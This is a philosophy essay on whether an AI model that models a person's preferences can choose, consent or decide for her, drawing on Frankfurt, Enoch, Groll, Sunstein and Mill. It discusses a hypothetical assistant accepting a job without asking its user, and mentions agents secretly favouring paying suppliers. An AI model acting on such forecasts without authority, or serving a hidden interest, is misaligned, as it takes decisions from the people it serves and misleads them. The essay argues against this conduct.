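In either form, the motive is easy to add to a preference profile, but it has no effect there, because "Ana wants to act in accordance with reasons" favours neither job. The motive makes a difference in Ana by leading her to examine her other motives. The assistant can record that she has it, but recording it involves no examination of her other motives.

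### Caring which desire wins

Perhaps the developers have left out the preferences that make Ana an agent. Harry Frankfurt describes what such preferences might be in an essay reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982). He imagines two drug addicts who each want the drug and also want to refrain from taking it. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to refrain. He has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire about which of his desires should move him to act. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire he acts on, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle that the first addict loses every time he gives in. A wanton may be clever and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his craving.

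A profile can include second-order volitions, which are a person's wishes about which of their desires move them to act. Suppose Ana is drawn to the hospital job both because she wants to live near her mother and because she is afraid of failing in the capital. She wants the first motive to move her and would be ashamed to act on the second. Including this in her profile will improve the assistant's predictions of her behaviour. But when the assistant accepts the job for her, neither motive moves her to act. She wanted to go home out of love rather than fear, and no one can fulfil that wish just by getting her the job.

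Adding the volition to the list also raises Watson's objection to Frankfurt's own account. Second-order desires are still desires, and a person might not care which of those wins either. She would then be a wanton one level up. The developers could add a third level and a fourth, but the same problem could recur at each. Frankfurt replies that someone who identifies decisively with a desire has settled the question at every level, because her commitment "resounds" through all of them. This may be true, but the decisiveness can't be another desire on the list, or someone could ask whether she cares about that one too.

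Watson holds that a person speaks through her values, meaning what she judges to be good, not through whatever she happens to desire. Velleman answered that people can be estranged from their values too. A woman with a strict upbringing may still disapprove of idleness long after she has concluded there is nothing wrong with it.

### Worthy and base

Frankfurt allowed that second-order volitions could be capricious. Charles Taylor thought that people typically do more than side with one desire over another. Taylor's "simple weigher" is deciding whether to have lunch now or swim first and eat afterwards. If he puts off lunch, it's only because he can't have both pleasures in the other order. A "strong evaluator" also judges the desires themselves, as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Tempted to run away, she stays because running would be cowardly. Better luck or planning wouldn't let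 her give in to the impulse and still be brave, since resisting such impulses is part of being brave.

Suppose Ana decides that much of what attracts her to the capital is vanity, a wish to have a grand title on her door, and that this wish should not count at all, however strong it gets. If the developers add a weighted preference against acting from vanity, a grand enough title will still outweigh it. They could instead give the title a weight of zero, and the profile would then rank the jobs as she does.

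Her judgement could be wrong. Perhaps she calls the desire vanity only because her family always mocked ambition. Taylor says such judgements put into words a sense of what matters that was unclear before, and that the words partly shape that sense. In one of his examples, a man who can't stop eating cream cake at first sees his struggle as one between dignity and degradation. Then someone persuades him that it is only about cholesterol and shortness of breath. He still wants to stop, but it is a different wish, because he no longer seeks self-respect by stopping. Taylor adds that one of these descriptions may be more truthful than the other.

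When Ana asks whether "vanity" is the right word, her answer may change what she wants. A model might predict that answer, and the prediction would be correct if it matched her conclusion, even if she were deceiving herself. But if she concludes that vanity draws her, she is right only if it really does. Adding the predicted judgement to her profile would therefore record what she would conclude, but not whether she would be right.

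### Acting on a principle

Christine Korsgaard holds that people make themselves by acting on principles. She borrows Plato's comparison between a person and a city. A city decides something when its constitutional procedure produces a result, not when rival groups fight in the streets and the strongest gets its way. Similarly, a person acts as a whole when she settles on a principle, not when one impulse merely beats the others. The principle has to apply to other occasions as well. Someone who followed each impulse with no thought of any other occasion would have no identity apart from the impulse of the moment.

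Ana might hold the principle that family comes before money. If the developers list it as a preference, it becomes one more weight, and something still has to settle how much it counts against the others. Lewis Carroll described a similar problem in logic in 1895. In his story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that it follows from them. Once Achilles does, the tortoise demands another premise linking the longer list to the conclusion. This can go on forever, because adding a rule to the premises is different from following it. A list of preferences also needs a rule for choosing a job, such as picking the one with the highest score. The assistant follows that rule, and adding it to Ana's profile wouldn't mean that Ana had followed it.

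This shows that a list can't choose by itself, but not that only Ana can apply her principle. Korsgaard would say that an assistant putting family before money on Ana's behalf does nothing to make Ana a person who puts family first. But Ana may already be one, having driven home every weekend for years, and one job accepted for her would hardly change that. Korsgaard's point has more force against an assistant that makes all such decisions, since Ana would then have a principle she never acted on.

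Taylor's essay gives a reason not to take self-creation further than Korsgaard does. Sartre used the example of his student, who was torn between staying with his mother and joining the war, to argue that people must invent their values. Taylor replies that if the student's choice created the moral claims on him, he could escape the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one no longer applied. He can't, because both claims bind him before he chooses.

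### The smaller apple

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists expect one preference ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes Ana ill and she wants it stopped so that she will feel better, her motive is sympathy. If it doesn't make her feel any worse off, but she thinks it wrong and is ready to do something about it, her motive is commitment.

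Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed. The second asks him which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

The second boy is making the replacement argument. Sen thinks his reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend eat well. The friend is eating well, so he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, perhaps to good manners. He now has the apple that a polite boy would have ended up with, but he hasn't been polite. (He may also just have been hoping for the large one.)

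Sen suggested that people also rank their possible preference rankings, to account for commitment. Ana might give the highest rank to a set of preferences in which she cares less about money than she actually does. This is close to Frankfurt's second-order desires, and someone could again ask what gives the higher ranking its authority.

The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees with Sen that commitment to others can lead a person to pursue goals that do nothing for her own welfare. He doubts Sen's later, stronger claim that a committed person can act on goals that aren't hers at all. Sen's example is an airline passenger who gives up the sunshine and lowers her window shade because her neighbour wants to play a computer game that she considers a waste of time. She doesn't share his goal. But Pettit argues that acting intentionally means pursuing some goal of one's own, and hers might be to be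 considerate.

If Pettit is right, the profile can include Sen's commitments after all, as goals. That makes the modeller's task easier, but it doesn't make the boy with the large apple right, because he couldn't be polite for his friend even if he knew everything about his friend's goal of being polite.

### The reductionist's reply

A reductionist about agency can accept nearly everything so far. When a pharmacy fills a prescription, someone reads it, someone checks the dose and someone hands over the tablets. The pharmacy is not a further member of staff. In the same way, the reductionist says, Ana is her desires, beliefs, second-order volitions, judgements of worth and principles, working together, so Velleman had no need to find one special state to play her part. If she cares which of her desires wins, this caring is a state too, with its own causes and effects. A list of preferences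 can't apply itself, but on this view that shows only that her states must operate together, not that anything must be added to them. Once they have worked as they should, no further ingredient called "Ana choosing" could be missing. Smith (2012) is among those who still defend the causal theory, in *Four objections to the standard story of action (and four replies)*.

*Agency and Alienation* rejects the causal theory, but agrees that it was a mistake to look for the agent among the states. It holds that the agent is a human being with a place in the world, and that an action is an event of her doing something. It notes that Alfred Mele, who keeps the causal theory, also thinks some of Velleman's problems disappear once we acknowledge that an agent is a human being who acts.

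Even so, the reductionist can't say that the assistant has done Ana's choosing. If Ana is these states working together, she chooses only when they work together in her. When the assistant accepts the job by email on Tuesday, the email results from a description of those states stored in a data centre. Ana's own wish to live near her mother and her worries about money have not yet led her to intend or do anything.

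The defender can reply that Ana's preferences did take effect, because they led her to write years of messages, and the model trained on those messages sent the acceptance. But the climber's case showed that a person's preferences can cause an outcome without making it the person's action. *Agency and Alienation* describes a closer case, in which a man tries to raise his arm and a neuroscientist intervenes and makes it rise. The arm goes up because the man tried, yet if anyone raised it, the neuroscientist did, because he pre-empted the man's own capacity to raise it. The assistant intervenes even earlier, before Ana has tried to do anything.

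Ana also doesn't control the assistant's email. According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that an action differs from a mere movement in that the agent controls it, whatever caused it. If Ana were typing the acceptance herself, she could stop at the last line, but the assistant's email will go out even if she changes her mind on Tuesday morning.

Better engineering might remove this difference. Suppose an implant tracks Ana's mental states from moment to moment, so that a change of mind would stop the email. If the implant waits until she has settled on the hospital before sending her acceptance, the assistant really is like a pen, and she has chosen by unusual means, as a paralysed woman does when she moves a cursor with a brain implant. But if it sends the email as soon as her preferences favour the hospital, while she is still making up her mind, it has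 pre-empted her, however closely it was tracking her. On Davidson's later view of intention, her desires and beliefs can all be in place before she intends to take either job.

The defender might appeal to another of Frankfurt's addicts, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive it if it faded. His craving would make him take the drug even if he wanted to resist, but Frankfurt thinks he still takes it freely, because he has made the craving his own. This addict is moved by his own desire and takes the drug himself. Ana may be just as delighted to learn that the assistant has accepted the hospital job, but she is approving, after the event, of something she didn't do.

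None of this proves that Ana should mind. A defender can give up the radical thesis, admit that Ana hasn't chosen, and go back to claiming that only the match with her preferences matters.

### A model that deliberates

So far, the assistant has predicted where Ana's thinking would lead without doing the thinking. Suppose a later model is so detailed that it deliberates. On Monday night it receives both offers. It remembers her mother's kitchen, worries about money, notices that it is using the rent in the capital as an excuse for being afraid, changes its mind twice and settles on the hospital. The assistant then sends the acceptance.

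No such duplicate of Ana exists. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that agents have in varying degrees: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. They say that people still specify most of the goals of current AI systems, and they leave open how far systems built on language models can progress towards genuine reasoning about what would happen if things were different. The duplicate would need a high degree of all seven capacities. It would also need to have Ana's memories and care about what she cares about.

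A model of a person's deliberation might still only simulate it, just as a computer model of a flood makes nothing wet. In that case nobody has chosen, and the assistant has acted on a forecast. But a program that imitates a pocket calculator really does add. If deliberating is more like adding than like flooding, a good enough imitation of deliberation is real deliberation.

The defender may then say that the duplicate is Ana, since it has all her memories, desires and ways of thinking, and these make her who she is. But the duplicate has settled on the hospital while Ana, at home eating risotto, hasn't made up her mind, so they aren't a single agent in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity may matter even without identity, so before the copying Ana might reasonably have cared about both of her successors. But they have been separate since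 then, and by Friday they could give different answers. The developers could try to reunite them by connecting the two so closely that each had the other's thoughts and either could stop the email. Ana would then have made the choice herself, with a larger mind, so nothing would have replaced her.

The remaining possibility is that the duplicate is a second agent. It cares which of its desires it acts on, asks whether its ambition is vanity, and acts on a principle. Velleman has argued that a robot driven to make its behaviour fit the story it tells about itself would be a genuine agent. But it is unclear what the duplicate decided. If it believed it was Ana, it was deciding where to live, but mistakenly, since it won't live in either place. If it knew what it was, it could only ask where Ana ought to work or what she would choose, and its answer would be advice or a forecast. On Chang's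 theory, too, the duplicate's commitment to living near Ana's mother would create a new reason for the duplicate, not for Ana.

A defender who accepts this description also has to explain why the developers may switch the duplicate off once it has answered the two employers. On this description, the duplicate chose the hospital job, not Ana. If her new colleagues ask why she took it, she can give the duplicate's reasons, and she may find them excellent. But she can't truthfully say she took the job for those reasons, because she was still thinking about it when the email went out.

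## Would have chosen and did choose: consent and authority

If Ana accepts the hospital job herself, she changes what other people are allowed to do. The hospital may then put her on the rota, turn the other candidates away, and complain if she doesn't arrive on her first day. A defender of the assistant can admit that Ana never chose the job but argue that her choice was unnecessary because she would have said yes. On this view, the fact that a person would have chosen something justifies whatever their actual choice would have justified.

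### A power that works only when someone uses it

Philosophers call consent a normative power because people can use it to change each other's rights and duties. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, quotes Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". Promising is another normative power. Someone who promises to come to lunch creates a duty to be there, and two people who accept an arbitrator give her the power to create new duties for them.

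Having the power to give permission is different from using it. Ana would happily lend her neighbour her bicycle, but he may not take it until she gives him permission, however well he knows her. People can even resent an act they would have allowed. Enoch credits Japa Pallikkathayil with the example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent anyone taking it without asking. A model can correctly predict that the colleague would say yes even though nobody has asked him.

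The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to hypothetical agreements in the 1970s. He was responding to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as the ones people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

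The painting's owner has learned something new, but the objection holds even if nothing changes. Suppose the assistant accepts the hospital job without telling Ana, so she misses her first day. The hospital may have a complaint against the company that runs the assistant, but it can't accuse Ana of breaking her word. She never gave it, and she isn't bound just because she would have.

### The transitivity argument

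Even so, what someone would have agreed to sometimes seems to matter. In Enoch's main example, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors usually need consent for this, and she can't give it, but it seems to help that she would have. Dworkin's objection is one reason to doubt that it really does. Enoch sets out another, which he calls the transitivity argument. For the patient, it goes like this:

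1. The doctor may give the blood because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the blood because of the patient's reasons.
5. So the fact that she would have consented does no work in justifying the transfusion.

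The first premise is the claim under attack, assumed here to see what follows from it. A defender of hypothetical consent who rejects the second premise would have to say that the patient would have agreed for no reason. That is implausible. We ask what people would say if they were awake or well informed because they would then respond better to the reasons they have.

The third premise depends on the word "because", which can refer to a cause or to a justification. Suppose a patient would agree only because her horoscope recommends it. The horoscope would cause her consent, but it wouldn't justify anyone in giving her blood, so the inference fails. Enoch doesn't rely on such cases. He grants everything up to the fourth line when each "because" refers to a justification.

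He rejects the final step, because a fact can explain or justify something even if it depends on deeper facts. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a cell would absorb any soluble substance, then solubility explains the absorption better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved her family, obeyed doctors blindly or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may give the blood in all these cases, but not if she would have refused, then the permission depends on her willingness, whatever her reasons. Finishing the paper is a reason for her to live, but the doctor need not take it into account.

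Enoch himself says that this reply removes an obstacle but doesn't show that hypothetical consent ever matters. He also thinks the reply may fail when the question is what someone would agree to if she were rational, because that may just be another way of asking which reasons are good. If so, the fact that an idealised Ana would say yes adds nothing to those reasons.

### What actual consent protects

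Enoch answers Dworkin by comparing consent with water. Hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because she wants something to drink. Whether hypothetical consent is equally useless depends on why people want actual consent. Enoch gives two reasons, both of which people call autonomy. The first is non-alienation, the value of living by one's own deep commitments, and the second is sovereignty, the value of having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide.

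Enoch explains non-alienation with two patients who would refuse a blood transfusion, a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds and a patient who is afraid of needles. They may be equally determined to refuse, but the Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal, while the anxious patient may want to be rid of his fear. Enoch uses Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires to describe this difference. Each patient may be conscious or unconscious, which gives four cases.

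| Patient | Conscious and refusing | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid of needles | A transfusion violates sovereignty | No serious problem |
| Christian Scientist | A transfusion violates sovereignty and non-alienation | A transfusion violates non-alienation |

Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the unconscious patient who fears needles. He isn't sure about the other three cases, but he is confident that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, whether she is awake or not.

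Sovereignty can be at stake even when deep commitments are not. In another of Enoch's examples, a father asks for the salt, and his daughter won't pass it because she is worried about his health. Salt isn't one of the father's deep commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his, even though he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch's most serious example is sex. If a person refuses, nothing about what they would have agreed to can make it permissible. He concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is non-alienation, but not when it is sovereignty.

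An assistant with a perfect model of Ana's preferences can therefore secure non-alienation by accepting a job that fits her deep commitments. But better forecasts don't increase her sovereignty. If the assistant accepts jobs without asking her, it makes the final decision about where she works, even if its accuracy rises from 95% to 100%.

A prediction can help Ana's sovereignty in a small way once she has made a decision. Enoch discusses a composer whose score contains a note that seems to be a mistake. Correcting it may respect the composer's sovereignty, since she has already decided what to write. Ana's assistant could likewise correct a wrong date in an acceptance letter she has written. But if the composer says she intended the note, nobody can claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it.

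Non-alienation also raises a difficulty for the model. Enoch imagines an unconscious man who is a committed Christian Scientist but who, if awake, would give in to his fear of death and ask for a blood transfusion. Doctors would give him the transfusion if they followed a forecast of his choice, but not if they followed a record of his commitments. Enoch finds the case unclear and suggests that both the choice and the commitments may count.

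### Being right about someone else's decision

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Daniel Groll, 2012) distinguishes two ways of taking account of what a person wants. Other people can treat her will as part of what is good for her, and if they treat it as outweighing everything else, Groll calls it substantively decisive. They can instead treat her will as structurally decisive, which means that it settles the matter and they don't act on their own view of her good, even if that view is correct.

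Suppose Ana orders risotto from two waiters on different evenings, and both bring it. The first brings it because he has worked out that it will make her happiest, and the second because she ordered it. Their behavior would differ only if the first waiter decided that she would be happier with something else, such as lamb. If Ana always orders what suits her best, he will always bring the dish she ordered, even though he never treats her order as an instruction he has to follow.

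The assistant was like the first waiter when asking Ana was valuable only for the information in her answer. An assistant with a perfect model of her preferences doesn't even need her order, and it can give her wishes more weight than anything else while still leaving her with no authority.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't start wearing earplugs. She has ignored her doctors' warnings, and a band she wants to see is in town tonight. Suppose a friend hides her keys because he has considered how much she will hate missing the concert and decided that her hearing matters more. Now suppose instead that he has a perfect model of Fatima, which predicts that she would decide to stay at home after another hour's thought, and he hides the keys to save her the hour. He is right about what she would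 decide, but he has still treated her evening as his to arrange.

Sheintul (2022) reports in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* that Groll thinks paternalism between competent adults always violates a right. That makes it wrong to some degree, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong.

Seana Shiffrin's 2000 account of paternalism explains how someone can wrong Fatima without misjudging her. According to Shiffrin, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's on a matter properly under her control, because they think theirs is in some way better. They need not aim at her welfare or reach a different conclusion from hers. So developers who let the assistant accept the job for Ana are paternalistic if they think their software decides more reliably than she does, or just more quickly. If they only find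 it inconvenient to ask her, the definition doesn't apply, but they have still made a decision that was hers to make, and they have less excuse for it.

The account presupposes that some matters are properly a person's own. We don't usually assign decisions to whoever would make them best. A neighbour who knows more about gardening than Ana doesn't gain a say over her garden. This counts against a defence of the assistant that someone might offer, that a decision stops being Ana's alone once a machine can make it equally well.

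### A patient, a friend and a guardian

The unconscious patient is a good case for the model. She can't decide and needs blood immediately, so the doctor isn't taking a decision away from her. He can only ask which treatment fits her commitments, and a good model might answer that more accurately than he can. For example, it could distinguish a Christian Scientist from a patient who fears needles. Philosophers and doctors disagree about how far this reasoning extends to other incapacitated patients. But the justification depends on her inability to answer, so if she will wake in an hour and the transfusion can safely wait, the doctor should wait and ask her, even if the model predicts her answer with certainty.

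Suppose Ana is late for dinner and a friend, without asking, orders her the risotto she would have ordered herself. Few people would mind, and the distinction between non-alienation and sovereignty doesn't imply that they should. Enoch (2024), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, says that in trivial matters an offence against autonomy is trivial too, and that whether it wrongs anyone depends on what the people involved owe each other. Friends usually allow each other to make small choices like this one.

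However, the friend's correct guess isn't what excuses him. He would have behaved just as well if he had ordered soup by a reasonable mistake, and guessing correctly would have been no excuse if Ana had been at the table and said she wanted to look at the menu first. How often he orders for her also matters. Enoch discusses someone who brings up holidays only after a good meal, because his partner is then more likely to agree. One such evening may be harmless, but Enoch thinks a relationship that nearly always worked this way would clearly fail to respect her autonomy. A friend who ordered every meal for Ana would have a similar problem, even if she liked all the food.

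A guardian who overrules a refusal is much harder to defend. Suppose Paul has a stroke and a court appoints his sister, Ana's aunt, as his guardian. Paul says firmly that he won't leave his flat. She moves him to the seaside anyway, citing a profile based on forty years of letters that indicates he wants to live there.

He has refused, and an accurate forecast would have included that, so she can't be relying on the profile to predict his answer. She must mean that the profile shows his deeper commitments, or what he would say if he thought more clearly. If she is right, she has a good reason to keep talking to him, but she still doesn't have his permission.

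If Paul can't understand the decision, his refusal may not settle it, and his sister may have to decide. Her authority would then come from his incapacity, and the profile would only guide her decision. She also needs evidence of his incapacity other than his disagreement with the profile, because otherwise any change of mind would count as a sign of incapacity.

People may sometimes briefly override someone's refusal because of what that person would have wanted. In Enoch's example, adapted from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who can't speak his language holds him back. This may be permissible because the man would have changed his plans if he had known about the danger. But once an interpreter explains the danger, the bystander can no longer appeal to what the man would have decided if he had known, because the man now knows and can decide for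 himself.

### Is the last word worth having?

The father doesn't get his salt and Paul loses his flat, but Ana gets what she would have chosen when the assistant accepts the hospital job. An objector can ask why she should value the power to bring about what will happen anyway. Enoch cites a 2010 article in which Mikhail Valdman argues that something close to sovereignty has no value. In 2017 Enoch left open a weaker form of the objection, that sovereignty may matter only because people who have the last word usually end up with lives that fit their commitments. If so, a perfect preference model would make sovereignty unnecessary.

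Enoch has replied to doubts about autonomy by comparing lives. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) describes people who stumble into a career, live in the only place ever open to them, or follow every rule of a cult leader. He thinks their lives lack something valuable, though they may contain much that is good. In *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) assumes that, other things being equal, a life is better for being shaped by the person's own values and choices.

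These comparisons don't answer the objection, because the people in them may not have got what they would have chosen. Assuming the disputed claim won't persuade someone who denies it either. In reply to Valdman, Enoch links to a clip from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and challenges his opponents to watch it and say that the hostess keeps her full autonomy. This appeal to intuition may not convince someone who feels that autonomy is lost only when the hostess is unhappy with the result.

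Enoch's political example is better because he stipulates that the outcomes match. He imagines a dictatorship that governs in line with the deep commitments of all its subjects but gives them no say. He grants that the match counts in its favour, but thinks its subjects still lack something that autonomy requires. The objector may reply that people distrust even a good dictator because he could change his policies tomorrow. That is surely part of the explanation, and it applies to an assistant whose developers can update it overnight. But a citizen without a vote can also complain that nobody has to ask her. Some of this complaint may concern the symbolic value that Scanlon described, and that value would matter less if an assistant treated everyone alike.

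Enoch's 2024 paper offers a more general explanation by comparing autonomy to archery. A skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke achieves less than if she had hit it because of her skill. Enoch thinks that full autonomy likewise requires a person's life to fit her commitments *because* she had the last word. In one example, he keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist. If he sees it in the cafeteria and leaves it, his lunch fits his commitments because of his own decision. If the owner has moved the bacon away from eye level to help him, he keeps his sovereignty, since he can still take it, and his lunch still fits his commitments, but the owner's arrangement explains much of why it does.

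Ana's assistant goes further than the cafeteria owner, because it leaves her nothing to decide. Her job fits her commitments, but not because of anything she decided. If Enoch is right, what's missing is the value of a connection between her decision and the outcome, and more accurate predictions can't supply it.

This doesn't show that the connection is worth much. A hungry person who sends an archer out for venison may not care whether the archer got it by skill or luck. Enoch accepts that autonomy comes in degrees and may sometimes have no value in trivial matters, so the objector may be right about dinner. He also leaves open whether a person's autonomy gives others any reason to act if she doesn't care about it herself.

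But a decision can belong to someone even if she gains little by making it. Ana may hardly use her bicycle, and her neighbour might return it before she notices, but it is still hers to lend. Enoch (2020) suggests that consent may keep some of its force even where autonomy isn't at stake, for instance because it has come to symbolise autonomy in a particular society. If a defender of the assistant convinced Ana that making the final decision about her dinner was worth nothing to her, she would have a good reason to give up that decision, but the assistant would have no authority over her dinner until she did.

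## Handing the choice over on purpose: shopping and voting

Ana could give the assistant that authority by telling it on Monday to order her dinners and renew her insurance until further notice. From then on it would be acting on her instructions. This is the best defence of the replacement argument's conclusion, because it needs none of the argument's three premises. Ana can hand over a decision even if she cares who makes it, hasn't settled what she wants and expects the assistant to make mistakes.

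### Choosing not to choose

*Choosing Not to Choose*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014), defends people who hand their choices over to others. People have limited attention, and they often know that they lack information or are prone to bias. Many would rather have an institution they trust pick their health or retirement plan, and some would pay it to. An employer or government that makes them choose anyway overrides what they want, which Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism.

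In Sunstein's view, whether someone should choose depends largely on the costs of deciding and the costs of errors. Suppose comparing insurance policies takes Ana an evening that she values at $100, and a wrong policy costs her $300. She picks the wrong policy 20% of the time, and the assistant does so 30% of the time. Deciding on the job offers takes a week of worry, which costs her the equivalent of $1,000, and a mistake costs $50,000. She gets such decisions wrong 10% of the time, and the assistant does so 15% of the time.

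| Decision | Cost if Ana decides | Cost if the assistant decides |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $100 + 20% × $300 = $160 | 30% × $300 = $90 |
| Job | $1,000 + 10% × $50,000 = $6,000 | 15% × $50,000 = $7,500 |

Ana should let the assistant choose her insurance but choose her job herself, although the assistant is the worse judge of both. The replacement argument requires a model at least as reliable as her own choice. Sunstein's case for delegating requires only that the model's extra mistakes harm her less than the trouble of deciding would. The amount Ana would pay to make a choice herself also counts against delegating it, but she would pay to avoid choosing insurance.

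Sunstein has also proposed shopping by prediction, in which a seller who knows a customer's tastes sends her goods without waiting for an order. If Ana signs up for this, she has delegated part of her shopping. She may not have delegated anything if the seller enrols her automatically and lets her opt out. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that some employees stay in a default pension plan only because they never look at the form. If Ana likewise overlooked a bookshop's notice that it had enrolled her, her silence wouldn't show that she wanted the shop to choose her books, even if she could return them.

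### What Ana has to keep

To delegate, Ana must know roughly what she is handing over and whom the assistant serves. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that, by default, the first successful AI agents will belong to platform companies and follow their business logic. If Ana believes that her assistant picks groceries to suit her, but it actually favours suppliers who pay its developers, she has not authorised the kind of shopping it is doing.

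Ana also needs to be able to set limits, such as a weekly budget or a rule to buy fair-trade coffee. A commentary from the University at Buffalo (2026) warns that people who use shopping agents may lose a sense of personal and ethical authorship, because even everyday purchases let them express judgement. A rule preserves some of this, since she uses it to decide about every future bag of coffee at once. It helps less when the price of fair-trade coffee doubles, because her rule and her budget then conflict and she hasn't said which matters more. The commentary also mentions the pleasure of looking forward to a purchase. The assistant could preserve much of that by telling her in March about the holiday it has booked for August.

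Ana can't enforce her limits unless she can find out what the assistant has done and why. Approving a list of sixty purchases with one tap is a poor way to review them. She would learn more by changing one detail and seeing whether the assistant's pick changes. The MIT Media Lab has built a tool that does this on ordinary shopping sites. It alters a price, alters a rating, or adds a psychological nudge before the agent sees the page. Researchers have used it to run more than 80,000 experiments on 17 agents. Few shoppers would do this themselves, but a consumer group could do it for them.

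Ana must also be able to take the decision back while it still matters. A dieter might reasonably want an assistant that waits a day before obeying a request for cake, since she can still change its instructions. But if no rival product can read Ana's profile, or if after ten years she no longer knows how to shop for herself, her right to dismiss the assistant is of little use.

When these conditions hold, Ana is exercising her agency because she has decided, for her own reasons, who will order dinner, but she still hasn't chosen the risotto.

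### Judgement without practice

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that perception, judgement and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice". He compared people's mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. He granted that someone who let others choose his plan of life might stay on a good path and out of harm's way, but asked what that person's worth as a human being would then be. Making an assistant more accurate does not answer this objection, because Mill had already allowed that the guidance might be good.

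Mill's claim is too strong if taken literally. A film critic exercises judgement without choosing anything, and so does Ana when she examines her assistant's record. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that people get worse at judging if they seldom have to decide, which is plausible. That risk depends more on Ana's delegated choices as a whole than on any one of them. If she hands over the insurance and spends the evening thinking about the job offers, she may use her judgement more than before. But if she hands over every difficult choice, one good decision to delegate won't give her the practice she would have got from making the later decisions herself.

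Koralus warns that people who face increasingly complicated decisions without help may become overwhelmed and ineffective, which he calls a loss of agency. But if they accept help, the priorities directing their lives may no longer come from them. He calls this a loss of autonomy and borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" to describe it.

Delegation within limits is a good answer to the first danger, but the second can undermine the safeguards. People can argue about whether a warning label on a bottle is fair because they all see the same one. Koralus points out that if each person's assistant frames a choice differently, they have no shared experience to discuss, so a slant is harder to notice. He also holds, citing Chang, that people partly discover their values by making decisions. An assistant involved in most of Ana's decisions could therefore shape the standards by which she judges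 it, and she might never see a reason to dismiss it, even though she still could.

Koralus wants assistants to behave more like good philosophy tutors, who make sure a student has considered the central questions without pushing her towards their own view. The aim is a judgement that Ana would still hold after a suitable range of further questions, though she needn't ask them all. In one of his examples, someone who has stocked his fridge with care can eat whatever is in it without much thought, because more thought probably wouldn't change his choice. By this standard, Ana can safely let an assistant choose her dinner if she would still endorse the choice after a few questions.

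Koralus accepts that asking questions can also be a way to manipulate someone, so he requires that the assistant itself be seeking the truth. Ana would have to trust that it was. Answering its questions would also take up some of the time she hoped to save.

### More popular, or more of the same

Researchers at Columbia Business School tested what agents pick when they choose on someone's behalf (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025, *The Basic B*** Effect*). They started with 110,000 choices that 1,000 American Facebook users had made about which pages to follow. For each user, they made 50 pairs of these pages and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised agent was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages the user followed and a short profile based on the user's status updates. The researchers compared the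 agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

In a second study, 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number from the same catalogue. The personalised agent had a summary of the participant's ChatGPT history. This time the researchers compared the agents' picks with the participants' own.

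The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Distinctive picks are those few other people make. Topical variety is how evenly the picks are spread across categories, such as sport and music on Facebook. The researchers measured psychological variety differently in the two studies. For the Facebook pages, it is how much the followers' psychological profiles differ from page to page, and for the catalogue, it is how much the picked items differ when each is represented as a list of numbers.

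| Measure | Facebook, generic | Facebook, personalised | Catalogue, generic | Catalogue, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical variety | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Columbia Business School's summary of an earlier version of the research overstates the findings when it says that people who rely on AI agents make choices that are more like other people's and less varied over time. Nobody in the Facebook study relied on an agent. That study compared the agents' picks with random ones, and a user choosing between two pages she liked might also have leaned towards the more popular one. The catalogue study has a better comparison, and its personalised agents made less popular picks than the participants did. The clearest result is that generic agents strongly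 favoured popular items. Personalised agents narrowed the range of a person's choices in both studies, but the effects were fairly small, and in the catalogue study only psychological variety fell.

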